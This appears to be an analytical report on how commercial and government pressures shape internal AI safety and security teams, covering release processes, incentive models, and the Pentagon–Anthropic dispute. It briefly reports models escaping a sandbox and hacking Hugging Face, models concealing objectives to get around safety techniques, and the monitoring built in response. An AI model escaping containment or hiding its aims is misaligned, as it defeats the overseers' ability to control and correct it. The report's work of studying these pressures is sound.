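# Organisational pressures on internal AI safety and security teams

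## What internal AI safety and security teams do

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to check their own products. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, design safeguards, and research how to make models behave as intended. Security teams protect models, computers and data from theft, intrusion and misuse, which now includes misuse by the company's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

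Much of this work began with voluntary promises by AI companies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied precautions to levels of model ability, and it promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes such policies as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. As a result, teams that first worked to keep their employers' promises now also produce evidence for regulators.

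### The kinds of team

Alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. They shape its training and test the trained model for deception, sabotage or goals that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes plans to assess Claude's tendencies regularly, using interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it).

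Other staff measure how much harm people could do by misusing a model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, they start with automated tests, each with a preset score that signals a possible problem. They can then run slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or sessions with human experts. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and check whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work or order precursor materials online.

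The hard part of testing a model for dangerous capabilities is getting it to do its best, and a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because an attacker would try the same. Even then, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the public log of its policy that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step before it answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the model.

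Safeguards staff assume that somebody will try to misuse the released product. Anthropic's October 2024 design had four layers. Access controls matched the protections to the customer, and classifiers (small models that screen text) filtered questions and answers in real time. Slower monitoring then checked the same traffic more thoroughly, and a response team looked for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions.

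Information security resembles that at any large technology firm, except that it protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic planned to require approval from several people before anyone could access the weights, and to plant decoys, including fake weights, to catch intruders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, staff screening and restricted network access for running models.

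Watching the company's own AI agents is a newer job that became urgent in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, reports that some of OpenAI's models escaped a confined test environment that summer, got online and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes precautions that start well before release. Researchers keep new models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and once employees begin to use a model, staff test its alignment and monitor its behaviour closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic wants to log all critical development work and have AI search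 the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or artificial.

Compliance and legal staff turn this work into documents that regulators can use. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The legal department oversees changes to the document. When the framework was released, OpenAI (2026) said the older *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation for handling the most serious risks.

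Organisation charts do not follow these divisions neatly. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until the summer of 2026, covered both alignment and the tests for dangerous abilities.

### Mandate, authority and the other basic terms

A team's mandate is the work the company formally assigns it, and the systems and risks that work covers. Mandates can exclude some risks and uses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and leaves political persuasion to other policies. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that could help with such weapons or attacks needs adequate safeguards against misuse before outside users get it, but not before Google's own employees use it.

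Authority is what a team can decide or block by itself, rather than only recommend. Accountability is about who must explain a safety decision, to whom, and with what consequence. The reporting line is the chain of managers above a team, who set its budget, priorities and promotions. Stan reports that this line at OpenAI has run to Mia Glaese, the Vice President of Research and Safety, since July 2026, after the company merged research and safety.

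A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which model abilities trigger which safeguards, tests or pauses. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google policies quoted above are examples. A release gate is the point where a model must pass a safety decision before release or internal use. A safety report, often called a "system card", is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks.

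### One model from training to release

OpenAI's model Astra is a good one to follow, because the company commented in public while the process was still running.

If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI applies its *Preparedness Framework* before training ends, using a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the unfinished model. Over a few days in early August 2026, its evaluations of Astra showed large advances in coding and hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. Critical is the framework's top level and means a new kind of danger, while High, the level below, means a large increase in an existing danger.

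Under that framework, the test results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel that OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more research. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report follows, which sets out how the harm could come about, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. Adequate safeguards must be in place before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level, which is why Astra caused problems so early.

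OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still referred to "preliminary evidence" about Astra and described work on its safeguards at every stage of training. The company told reporters the same day that it had paused training for two weeks. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, making it the first model to reach that level. It did so because it judged that Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The post also covered the safeguards for release.

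Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without involving the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation during training, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still writing the rules for this at the time.

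Anthropic's process focuses less on individual models. A system card accompanies each release, but the main document is a Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, usually hear afterwards. But both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

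Google gives the least detail about who makes decisions. Its April 2026 framework carefully describes early-warning tests, alert thresholds, and a written safety case for a model that reaches a critical level, but it leaves the decision that the remaining risk is acceptable to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary, calls the governance section thin, which seems fair, since that section is a single paragraph and names no one. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* partly fills the gap by stating that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases.

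The table shows arrangements as of late 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*, but it still applied that framework to Astra in September. Its May 2026 governance document also refers readers to the same decision rules. "Not public" means the company's framework does not name the person or group.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
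| Tests the model | Research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement abilities, under the head of safety, Saachi Jain | In-house experts; names not public | Internal and external experts; team not public |
| Writes the findings | Not public | The same experts, who draft the Risk Report | Not public |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate advisory panel; staff give feedback on the draft | Not public; legal, compliance and safety reviews take place |
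| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum; members not public |
| May review the decision | Board committee; the full board can reverse it | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, and in some cases must approve it | Not public; a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements the forum |

### The company employs its own checker

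Nearly everyone in that table draws a salary from the company whose model is being examined, or sits on its board. This is the central difficulty with internal safety work, and Anthropic's rules for outsiders who formally review its Risk Reports show how large it is. Reviewers and anyone above them in their own organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Anthropic's safety staff could not meet these conditions, and no other company's safety staff could meet equivalent ones, simply because they are employees.

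Anthropic writes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and that meeting them can require sacrifices from other parts of the business. It also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, the whole industry adopt controls on internal models strict enough to bind every employee, including the chief executive. Someone on the security team would then have to enforce those controls against the person at the top of their own reporting line.

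Internal teams do most of the safety checking for now, and there are still good reasons to keep it inside the company. Employees can test a half-trained model, read the logs and change the training when they find a problem, whereas outsiders depend on the access the company grants. The alternative, external review, is not yet mature. Anthropic describes full external review as an experiment, with no well-established organisations to carry it out, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first embedded outside assessors only in November 2026.

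### Pressure and effect

This conflict of interest can put pressure on safety decisions, but it does not prove that safety loses. A pressure is an incentive or a demand, such as a launch date, a rival's new model or an executive's impatience. An effect is a safety decision that came out differently because of that pressure, as when a team cuts a test short or the company releases a model over an objection. A pressure may not have such an effect, because staff may resist, a written commitment may hold, or the incentive may partly favour caution, since a company whose models break into other people's servers can lose customers.

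Some pressure is written into the rules. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. A member might read that as a reason to go easy on a launch, or as a sensible reminder to avoid needless disruption. The wording alone doesn't show which interpretation members followed in any given case.

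The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. According to Constantin, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares to the public. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for these risks all reported to the head of safety. Neither side disputes that separate leaders are now responsible for separate subjects. A coming share sale is a real pressure, and a reorganisation may weaken a team, but neither account identifies a safety decision that changed as a result.

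Meanwhile, OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks, which commercial incentives alone would not predict. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had halted any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The cause is not entirely clear. According to Fortune, the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level, which would mean the rule worked as intended. The pause also followed a very public embarrassment, although OpenAI said that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

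Effects in the other direction would be harder to see from outside. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for the decision. It does not promise to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though employees can ask for a summary. If the chief executive overrode the group, OpenAI could keep its promise without disclosing the disagreement. The public would then learn of it only from staff who had seen the recommendation, or from documents the company had not meant to release.

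## How commercial incentives reach a safety team

An executive sets a launch date, a finance department sets a budget, and the staff own shares that gain value if the product sells. Any of these commercial pressures can reduce the amount of checking a safety team does, even though orders to skip a test are rare and nobody may have decided that safety matters less.

### Rivals and investors

By August 2026, Google had fallen behind its competitors and was months late with the most powerful version of its flagship model, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Frustrated researchers were leaving for start-ups, or for OpenAI and Anthropic, which could offer them shares ahead of a stock market listing. Google had also pledged to spend up to $205 billion on AI that year. It put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of AI research and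 operations, and the spending put him under pressure to show results quickly. The article doesn't mention safety staff, but Google reviews models for safety before launch, so each extra week of review delays a late model further.

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 1,300% more than a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which began to worry some investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked several Anthropic models and partly to OpenAI's impressive Astra. If that is right, a company can lose sales within a few months of a rival's good release.

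Anthropic could easily afford a short delay. It had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and its operations were bringing in cash. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The cash covers about a sixth of that, and the rest has to come from future sales or investment.

Those investors have less formal power than shareholders usually do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 14%, but strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Investors unhappy about a delayed model therefore can't outvote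 the founders, but they can put pressure on the company through its share price by selling their shares or refusing to put in more money.

### Shares for the staff

Anthropic's employees have a large financial stake in its share price. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, the largest listing ever. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and were back to around $95 by the afternoon. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's expected wealth at over $40 million, with at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of that wealth still depended on the later share price.

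OpenAI's employees are still waiting for the company to go public. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing, probably to 2027. The delay prolongs the period in which a bad safety finding could lower the company's IPO price, and it is the background to the disputed reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

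People who join a company for its mission can still have a financial incentive to help it succeed. Anthropic evidently wants employees who care less about money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company has asked job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about AI workers who put money first. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Anthropic matches employees' gifts by up to three to one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders' pledge is not binding and that the amount given by founders, employees and the company depends on the share price, so even an employee who plans to give everything to charity has a reason to want the price to rise.

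### Accidents that never happen

A company can count a new product's users within days and its revenue within weeks, but it can't count the accidents its safety team prevented. If testers delay a model by a month and nothing goes wrong afterwards, the company can't tell whether the delay averted a catastrophe or achieved nothing.

Even ten years without a serious accident give a manager almost no evidence that a safety team was worth its budget. Suppose the team halves the yearly chance of such an accident, from 2% to 1%. The chance of avoiding one for ten years then rises only from about 82% to about 90%.

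Managers also cannot simply measure how safe the models are today. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Safety work has always been harder to measure than sales, and by this account the gap could widen.

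### Paying one person for two tasks

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs like this, in which some tasks are harder to measure than others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid for their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure badly.

A simplified version of their model fits an engineer who both ships products and makes them safe. The engineer puts effort e₁ into shipping and e₂ into safety, and neither can fall below zero. The company's reward is a₁e₁ + a₂e₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the rates for each kind of effort. These can include promotion and status as well as money. The effort costs the engineer

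½(e₁² + e₂²) + g·e₁·e₂.

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The final term, with g between 0 and 1, means that work on one task makes the other harder, because both draw on the same time and attention.

Now take an engineer who does only shipping. The best choice is e₁ = a₁, the point where a little more effort costs as much as it earns. A first small unit of safety work would earn a₂ and cost g·e₁, which equals g·a₁. So the engineer does no safety work at all unless a₂ is greater than g·a₁. Above that threshold, the engineer balances the reward and the extra cost for each task:

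a₁ = e₁ + g·e₂ and a₂ = e₂ + g·e₁.

Solving the two equations gives e₁ = (a₁ − g·a₂)/(1 − g²) and e₂ = (a₂ − g·a₁)/(1 − g²), as long as neither is negative.

With g = 0.5 and a₁ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A safety reward of 0.4 is below the threshold and produces no safety work, while a reward of 0.8 produces 0.4 units of safety work and reduces shipping to 0.8. The table adds two more cases.

| Who does the work (g = 0.5) | Reward for shipping, a₁ | Reward for safety, a₂ | Shipping effort, e₁ | Safety effort, e₂ |
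|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer does both | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| One engineer does both | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One engineer does both | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Two people, one task each | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the third row, the company has increased the reward for shipping while the reward for safety is unchanged, and safety work has stopped. An upcoming share listing could have this effect if employees believe that new products will raise the share price.

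The last row supports giving safety work and shipping to different people. A person who does only safety work has no shipping to neglect, so even the low reward of 0.4 produces some effort. Holmström and Milgrom similarly found, in their full model, that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to some workers and the hard-to-measure tasks to others. In that model, the employer sees only a noisy measure of each kind of effort and the worker dislikes risk. Where one person has to do both kinds of task, the employer may do best to weaken the reward for the measurable one, or even to pay a flat salary, which is roughly the opposite of what large grants of shares do.

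The simplified model leaves out the fact that many safety researchers would do the work for its own sake. It also leaves out authority. A product manager can ignore a separate safety team's report, however hard the team worked on it. Separation may also mean that safety staff know less about how a system fails, because they didn't build it. A company that creates separate jobs but pays everyone in the same shares partly undoes the separation, because safety testers can still decide how hard to argue against shipping a product, even though they can't ship one themselves.

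### What a two-week delay is worth

Even if every employee does exactly what is best for the company, the company may release a model too early, because it doesn't bear all the harm that a disaster would cause.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a model's release by two weeks costs the company $2 billion and reduces the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If a disaster would cost society $10 trillion, the delay saves society $10 billion on average, five times what it costs the company. But the company can lose at most what it is worth, say $500 billion, so the delay saves the company only $500 million on average, a quarter of the cost. A company that looked only at its own finances would therefore release the model without the delay.

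Society gains from the delay if it lowers the risk by more than 0.02 percentage points, but the company gains only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.4. In the wide range between those figures, a safety team can be right about the public interest and still be asking its employer to lose money. No test can estimate the risk that precisely. A tester who suspects that a delay would remove 0.1 points of risk can't prove the true figure isn't 0.01, and colleagues who want to launch have good reason to prefer the lower number.

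The assumed cost of delay is probably too high for the companies of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz cites, is about $2.6 billion every two weeks, and the older models would keep selling while a new one was delayed. The assumed limit on losses may be too low. Investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and a company with that much to lose would roughly break even on the delay. A higher valuation can therefore make a company more careful, although the cost of a delay probably grows with the company.

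One delay would make little financial difference to most employees. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's at its offer price, someone with $40 million in shares would bear about $53,000 of a $2 billion loss. That seems too little to corrupt anyone. If shares do affect safety decisions, the effect is more likely gradual, built up over years in which the employee's own success is tied to the company's.

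### The race to be first

Much of the cost of delay depends on what rivals do in the meantime, although the calculation treats it as fixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the first counts. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

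A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises that chance by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. Against that gain, it has made its own victory more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

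s = μ/(n·e),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

When μ (how much ability matters relative to risk-taking) and e (how much each team minds losing) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), both choose full safety. A larger μ also leads teams to choose more safety, because risk-taking then has less effect on who wins.

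Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety could put it ahead. AI companies publish test scores with every major release, so they know a lot about how they compare.

The model assumes that there is a single winner, that nobody can regulate the race or agree to slow it, and that safety never improves the product. In the actual market, several companies sell competing models at once, and Google remained a very large AI company after months of delay. Losing a few weeks to a rival is much less serious than losing everything, so the model probably overstates the pressure on an ordinary release. It would fit better if a company believed that one step, such as AI that improves itself, would decide the contest. Anthropic has told investors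 something close to this. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

The companies' talk of slowing down follows the same logic. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause on its own, and Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would adopt the "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry did, except for admitting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI did pause training alone in August 2026. Its representatives later told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with other companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). An agreement would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, so a company might want one even while it refuses to stop alone.

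### When safety pays

Safety work can improve a product, although the discussion so far has assumed that it only takes time away from doing so. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained models on human judgements of their answers, a technique that came out of alignment research. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In the multitask model, g is negative in this case. With g = −0.5, a₁ = 1 and no reward for safety, the engineer still puts 0.67 units of effort into safety work because it makes shipping easier.

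Business customers also give AI companies a reason to be careful. A bank or a hospital that lets an AI agent into its systems has a lot to lose if the agent leaks data or deletes files. Anthropic led the AI race in June 2026 largely because it had focused early on such customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Safety may have helped win those contracts, but this doesn't establish that it did, since the customers also wanted models that were good at coding. Some customers, however, dislike restrictions. After Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, it warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

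Liability should in principle solve the problem in the delay calculation by making the company pay for the harm it causes, but a company can't pay more than it has. A firm that can't pay for the whole of a disaster has too little reason to prevent it, which Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Insurance could help, because an insurer can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. But Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. Liability and insurance therefore encourage much more care about ordinary harms than about the worst ones.

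Reputation is probably the strongest commercial reason for safety, because a company can lose it quickly. OpenAI's pause, for example, came after the Hugging Face attack. Reputation also helps with recruitment. But as a company grows, it may want the good opinion of different people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic after its listing as losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

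The market seems to reward a company for preventing failures that its customers can see, such as data leaks or an agent failing mid-task. It offers much less reward for work on rare catastrophes or on models that only the company's own staff use. A safety team that covers all of these may find the customer-facing work easy to fund and the rest very hard.

### Warnings as marketing

Some critics argue that the companies' safety warnings are good for business. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Both companies were also planning to sell shares. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to win over investors. He argued that the largest companies could also hold back smaller competitors by presenting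 themselves as the safest bet. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector", he said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected instead that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in warfare.

The companies answered that their concern was not new. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its pause in training. The pause is the better reply because, unlike calling for regulation, it required a sacrifice. Still, a warning can be both sincere and profitable, and a company's motive for giving it doesn't determine whether the danger is real.

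Anthropic's share filing is a partial test of whether its warnings are mainly meant to impress investors, since one would then expect to find the boldest ones there. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 for Meta. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in such filings largely to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so length alone proves little. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company devoted very little of the space to risks facing anyone other than investors. Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

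That counts against the simplest version of the charge. Anthropic seems to have judged that investors wanted to hear that it was a normal company with good prospects, and would not pay more for a promise of expensive caution. Its public message was different. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

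A company that profits from looking careful has a reason to pay for safety work that outsiders can see, such as published tests, long safety reports and research papers. It has less reason to pay for a search of internal logs that nobody outside will read, or for a test likely to produce an embarrassing result. Holmström and Milgrom's problem can then appear within safety work itself, as staff spend more time on the visible tasks and less on the others.

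## How governments put pressure on safety teams

A government can buy AI models, regulate them, criticise the companies that build them, and push domestic companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Each role affects a safety team differently. A customer can decline to buy a model that refuses too many requests, while a regulator can require a document and fine a company that fails to provide it or falsifies it. A critic in a legislature often can't force a company to do anything, but can embarrass it and call for hearings. A government that backs a national race can reward speed with contracts and political support, and treat a long safety test as help for a rival country.

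### The Pentagon's demand

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin later set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control.

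These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and the one monitoring tool on the military version recorded risk scores that the company couldn't read. The safeguards staff who watch commercial traffic for misuse therefore had little to do once the military had the model.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, including one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them partly by saying that the company's training and testing had not shown Claude to be reliable enough for either use. He added that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so better test results might not have changed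 its answer.

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its limits on use. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

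The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Hegseth objected to the principle that a supplier could veto a lawful military operation.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also barred defence contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

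### Two courts, two answers

The government argued that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it failed when soldiers needed it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January.

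Anthropic suggested that this last episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanction that he did not object to the operation. The District Court describes a 2025 case of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

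| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Main reason | The government punished protected speech, and Anthropic did not fit the law's definition | Anthropic's power to shape Claude was a risk, whatever its motive |

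Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the result. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but could not use that freedom to punish a critic. She also struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority in Washington accepted Hegseth's argument that overly restricted models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, but not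 a supplier that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

By the time of these rulings, the argument was mostly about future versions of Claude. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access a model already running on military systems. The government replied that the company could still build unwanted behaviour into the next one. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and outside firms test every new model before approving it, and that the record contained no explanation of why this wasn't enough. Government lawyers had argued in July that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

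Many safety researchers would agree with the lawyers, since tests can miss behaviour that a model hides. But this problem applies to every supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic.

The appeals ruling treats shaping a model's behaviour as a possible security risk. Safety teams routinely teach models to refuse some tasks as part of alignment work, and under the majority's reading this can count as manipulating a product to deny its function, even if the motive is good. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. A company that wants defence contracts now has a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to tell its safety staff to leave refusals out of military models. This is an inference from the ruling, and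 no public evidence shows that a company has done it.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

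### The price of refusing, and the rival's deal

Anthropic told the District Court that the full sanctions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had asked how the dispute would affect them. Lin blocked most of the measures within a month, and Anthropic still completed its record share listing in November. A smaller company might have gone out of business before the case was decided.

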